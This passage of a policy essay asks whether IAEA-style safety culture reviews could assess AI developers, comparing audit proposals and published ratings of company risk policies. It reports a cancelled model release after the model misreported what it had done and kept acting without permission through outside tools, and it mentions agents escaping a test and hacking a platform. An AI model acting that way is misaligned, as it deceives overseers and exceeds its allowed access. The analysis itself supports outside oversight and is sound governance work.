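Plants that ask for a safety culture review are probably not typical. Managers who invite outsiders to interview their staff are likely to be more open to criticism than those who do not, and may already have decided to make changes. If such plants improve afterwards, that is weak evidence of what a review would do at a plant forced to accept one.

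Publication adds a second filter, because the state decides what to release. The Dutch parliament has published the full report on the Borssele mission (IAEA, 2015), but the file on the IAEA's website contains only the introduction and main conclusions. That file includes the finding of weak leadership for safety, but omits the findings that staff assumed they were safe and that so many of them rarely saw a manager. The Netherlands has also published unflattering results from Petten, so publication is not limited to successes, but a country willing to publish such results is unlikely to be representative.

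Accident statistics would take decades to show even a large benefit from the IAEA's reviews, so the agency has a fair defence when asked to prove that they prevent accidents. Suppose 400 reactors each have a 1 in 2,000 chance of a serious accident every year, and a review halves that risk. If half of the reactors are reviewed, the expected number of accidents over ten years is one among the 200 unreviewed reactors and 0.5 among the 200 reviewed ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

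That defence does not apply to lesser events. The sites in the American study averaged about one unplanned shutdown for every 7,000 hours of operation in 2010, which is frequent enough to compare groups of plants. The IAEA or a national regulator could track shutdowns, radiation doses and the results of repeated staff surveys at plants before and after a review, and at similar plants without one. If several plants asked for a review at about the same time, the agency could choose at random which to visit first and use the others as a comparison while they waited. With so few safety culture missions, clear results might take years, but the agency could start with its OSART missions, which are far more numerous.

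## What would carry over to an AI developer, and what would have to change?

At least three groups of researchers have proposed that outsiders assess the safety culture of AI developers. Two cite the IAEA's reviews as a precedent, but all three would use the results in ways the agency avoided with SCART.

### Three proposals

In an early proposal, *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) argued that a company should have to show a regulator that certain disasters are sufficiently unlikely before it may develop or deploy a high-risk AI system. Their illustrative limit on the probability of AI-enabled biological weapons causing a major global security risk is 1 in 100,000. As part of its case, the company could submit evidence of its safety culture or earn high enough scores from independent assessors.

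Wasil and colleagues list much the same methods as the IAEA, though they attribute its safety culture assessments to OSART and do not mention SCART. The required scores differ more from SCART, which had no pass mark and kept its ratings within the team. It is also hard to see how a culture score would help establish odds of 1 in 100,000, given that survey scores at American nuclear sites were associated with at most a fifth of the variation in performance.

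In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review recent treaty proposals and draft their own. Their treaty would cover any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Accredited private auditors would check whether the model's developer had adequate risk procedures and a safety culture. The paper cites the IAEA's site visits and interviews as a precedent, but the treaty's audits would be compulsory. Governments would have to halt work on a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The draft does not specify what should happen if a company's models pass but its safety culture is poor.

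The most detailed plan is in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). It proposes that outside auditors check leading developers' claims about safety and security, using staff interviews and confidential records, such as those showing how the company allocates its computing power. Auditors would periodically examine governance and safety culture in depth, and do extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident. The board and executives would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

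Much of this resembles SCART. Auditors could widen their inquiry as problems came up, and the company could correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. But the IAEA starts out fairly trusting of its hosts, whereas the highest of Brundage and colleagues' four levels of assurance would rule out serious deception by the company. They concede that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

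### What outsiders can see now

Most outside assessments of AI developers rely on public information and publicly available products, according to Brundage and colleagues. One example is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) from SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk. The paper scores 12 companies' published policies on catastrophic risk against 65 criteria. Three of the criteria concern culture: the tone leaders set, everyday attention to risk, and whether staff can speak up.

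Anthropic had the highest culture score, 63 per cent, which is the average of its scores on those three criteria:

- It scored 50 for tone, because it had committed itself publicly to developing AI responsibly and to withholding models that could cause catastrophic harm until it had adequate safeguards.
- It scored 50 for attention to risk, because it requires regular training in information security.
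- It scored 90 for speaking up, because it promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy, protection from retaliation, and no contract terms that could stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

Such promises are worth having, but a SCART team would have treated the policy as background reading and asked whether anyone had used the anonymous channel, and what happened to them afterwards. xAI's result shows the weakness of scoring documents. Its culture score was 58 per cent, second to Anthropic's, partly because it wrote that it "seriously considers safety and security" and might survey its employees. Its score for measures to reduce risk was 5 per cent, the lowest of the 12.

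Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company's documents may not reflect its practice, and suggest interviews as one way to check. Documents can also change much faster than habits. While they were finishing the study, Anthropic issued a new version of its policy that moved away from unilateral commitments to pause. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported on another outside review that found leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. A policy change may follow a change in culture, or it may bring the text into line with what staff were already doing.

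Governments have also started to rely on developers' risk policies. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must give theirs to the EU AI Office. A California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own policy. In both cases, officials still need a way to find out whether staff follow the policy.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would give outside safety researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the company's pilot programme appeared much more restrictive. Researchers based inside a company could learn a good deal about its culture if they were free to talk to staff. It is unclear whether any outside team has yet carried out SCART-style interviews at an AI developer.

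### Which attributes would work?

SCART's attributes describe how people behave, so many of them depend little on the technology. The table sorts six of them by how well they would probably fit an AI developer. This sorting is a judgement, since the attributes were written for nuclear plants.

| Attribute | Fit | Question for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Open reporting of errors | Usable as it stands | What happened to the last person who reported a serious problem with a model? |
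| Resources for safety | Usable as it stands | How much of the computing power that safety teams requested did they get? |
| Time pressure | Usable as it stands | Which tests did you shorten or drop to meet the last release date? |
| Use of operating experience | Needs translation | Which incidents at other developers have changed your own testing? |
| Safety during change | Needs translation | Who decides that a change to a model requires a new safety review? |
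| Relationship with the regulator | Presupposes a nuclear licence | Which authorities could stop a release, and what do you tell them? |

Open reporting may be the most urgent of these. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) described a study in which AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns because they feared for their reputations. If that is true at the leading developers, a reviewer who sat in on meetings would hear little disagreement and might mistake their silence for confidence, so private interviews would be the better test.

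Operating experience is harder to carry over because what counts as an event is much clearer at a nuclear plant. An unplanned shutdown counts, but it is less clear whether a model lying during an internal test would. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field, describes a proposal that developers decide in advance which incidents they will report. Until they do, a reviewer will struggle to tell a company with few problems from one that does not record them.

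The SCART attribute on change covers reorganisations. AI developers reorganise too, but their products also change in ways they cannot fully predict. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) notes that ChatGPT's underlying model and the ways people could use it both changed completely in less than a year. It also warns that larger models can acquire abilities that nobody foresaw. A reviewer would therefore have to ask about changes to models as well as to the organisation.

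Only part of the attribute on regulators would carry over to an AI developer. A nuclear plant must have a sound relationship with its regulator while remaining responsible for its own safety. An AI developer can also take responsibility for safety, but it may deal with several authorities, none of which has the established role of a nuclear regulator.

### The example of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told him the model had regressed in two ways: it was not always honest about what it had and had not done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

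This looks like a good safety culture at work, because researchers spoke up and the company gave up a launch. But OpenAI also had other reasons to hold the model back:

- A model that misreports its own work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one.
- OpenAI already had new models to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.
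- The company was under scrutiny. Its agents had escaped from a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, after which it paused much of its model development for two weeks, as the journalist Seetharaman reported.
- It was preparing for an expected stock market listing, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That could have made a launch more tempting, or a scandal more costly.

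Formal rules may also have played a part. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as people intend and can block it before the company uses it internally. Such a rule can stop a model even if most staff do not care about safety.

The same difficulty arises when two companies make different choices. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was pausing some model work, days after Anthropic had insisted that its safeguards were solid enough to continue. OpenAI may have been more cautious, or Anthropic may have been better prepared.

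To find out what the GPT-6.1 decision meant, a reviewer might ask the researchers who tested the model:

- Who raised the problem first, and how long did it take managers to respond?
- Did anyone ask you to repeat a test or soften a conclusion?
- If the model had to pass an evaluation before internal use, why did these problems nearly reach the public?
- When did managers last overrule a concern like this, and how did they treat the person who raised it?

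And the managers:

- Did you decide what result would be good enough before you saw the results?
- Who could have released the model anyway, and who could have stopped them?
- What would you have done if a rival had been about to launch something better?

The question of who could stop a release matters because safety may otherwise depend on one cautious executive. Manheim and colleagues note that managers in crewed spaceflight gave people at lower levels more power to veto decisions. The reviewer would also want to examine a release that went ahead despite objections, because it would probably reveal more about the culture than a cancellation the company was happy to confirm.

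### Obstacles

The IAEA could compare a plant with international safety standards, but there is no agreed standard of good practice for AI developers. Hatz found that researchers often cite the lack of consensus about AI's risks as a limit of the nuclear analogy. Manheim and colleagues expect any standard written today to be inadequate within a year, and propose a standing board to keep audit standards up to date. Outdated standards are a serious problem for technical tests but a smaller one for culture, because punishing people who report errors will still be bad practice when the next model appears. Companies could also copy one another's good practices. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a developer with the best governance commitments found among the 12 companies would score 75 per cent, against a median of 20.

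Using peers as reviewers would be a problem because they mostly work for rivals. A Finnish engineer who reviews a Spanish reactor gains little commercially, whereas an engineer from a competing AI developer could learn what the host plans to release and when. Companies that exchange such plans also risk breaking antitrust law. A review could instead use academics, former employees and safety specialists from other industries, and keep commercial plans out of its report. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Longer periods would leave reviewers knowing less about current practice. But SCART's behavioural scientists did not need to have worked at a rival plant, and behavioural scientists reviewing an AI developer would not need to have worked at a competitor.

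Trade secrets are easier to deal with. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show confidential information to financial auditors and potential buyers. They suggest that only part of the audit team should see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. A culture review should need less of this material than a technical audit. Reviewers can judge whether managers ignored a warning without having a copy of the model, as long as they understand the warning.

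SCART's ban on reviewers from the host country would exclude too many of the people who understand AI development, since a handful of countries have most of the expertise. The ban was meant to keep the team independent. An AI review could do that more directly by excluding anyone with a job, shares or another financial interest in the developer. This would rule out former employees who still own shares. Governments might prefer reviewers from their own country if the work involved state secrets.

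The IAEA sent its final SCART report to the national regulator, but an AI review may have no obvious equivalent recipient. Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full report to the board and, in some cases, to regulators. OpenAI's policy lets a board committee review management's safety decisions and the board reverse them, so a report sent to OpenAI's board would reach people who could act on it. But Stelling and colleagues found a board-level risk committee, or something close to it, at only three of the 12 companies. Even a strong board cannot fully replace a regulator, because it has a duty to the company.

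SCART reviews are also slow. A mission could take a year to arrange, and a host had to wait at least three years for a full reassessment, while OpenAI released three models in September 2026 alone. This difference in pace matters less than it seems to, because a company does not develop a new culture with each model. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing culture periodically and releases as they happen, and letting findings lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Sensible triggers for an early culture review might include a new chief executive, a merger or a stock market listing.

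The hardest obstacle may be that AI models do more and more of the work, and staff interviews do not cover them. Reviewers could question the models, but GPT-6.1 Astra was not always honest about its own actions. Records are more promising. OpenAI's overview of GPT-6 Astra mentions monitoring of everything the model does during a task, including its written reasoning. Reviewers could sample those records, then ask staff who reads the alerts and what they did about the last one. People still decide how much to delegate and how closely to check the models' work, so their attitudes would still matter. But a SCART-sized team would need technical help to see the results of those decisions.

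### Can one review serve both the company and the public?

SCART was largely confidential and meant to help the host improve. By contrast, Wasil and colleagues want evidence that a regulator can act on, and Brundage and colleagues want conclusions that users, investors and insurers can trust. Because these readers cannot question the staff themselves, they need clear criteria and an auditor whom the company cannot silence. None of the 12 companies in Stelling and colleagues' study committed to letting outside evaluators report without interference.

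Publishing an audit's verdict makes it more useful to outsiders, but it also makes it riskier for staff to be candid. Suppose an engineer's team skipped a test. If she admits this to a confidential reviewer, the reviewer can ask why and help the company fix the cause. If the admission could lead to a bad public verdict, her managers have a reason to rehearse her answers with her, and she has a reason to go along. If she owns shares in the company, honesty could also cost her money.

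Managers have similar incentives. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) covers the agency's safeguards rather than its safety reviews, but it makes the related point that developers may be more willing to hand over lists of computer hardware if the lists stay confidential.

As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues propose giving the company's leaders a full report and everyone else a redacted one. This should work well for facts that auditors can check against records, such as whether a model passed the required tests before its release. It will probably work less well for fear and mistrust, where the only evidence may be what employees are willing to say. Redacting the public version to protect the company's secrets does not protect employees from the executives who read the full one.

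A developer could instead have two reviews. One team would interview staff in confidence and give the company its findings without names. Public auditors would check the records and report whether the company had acted on the first team's advice. The two teams would need different members, or staff would assume that whatever they told one would reach the other. The teams would also need to agree in advance on an exception to confidentiality. If the confidential team learned that managers were hiding a failed test just before a release, it would have to tell someone outside the company, and staff should know that before they agree to talk.
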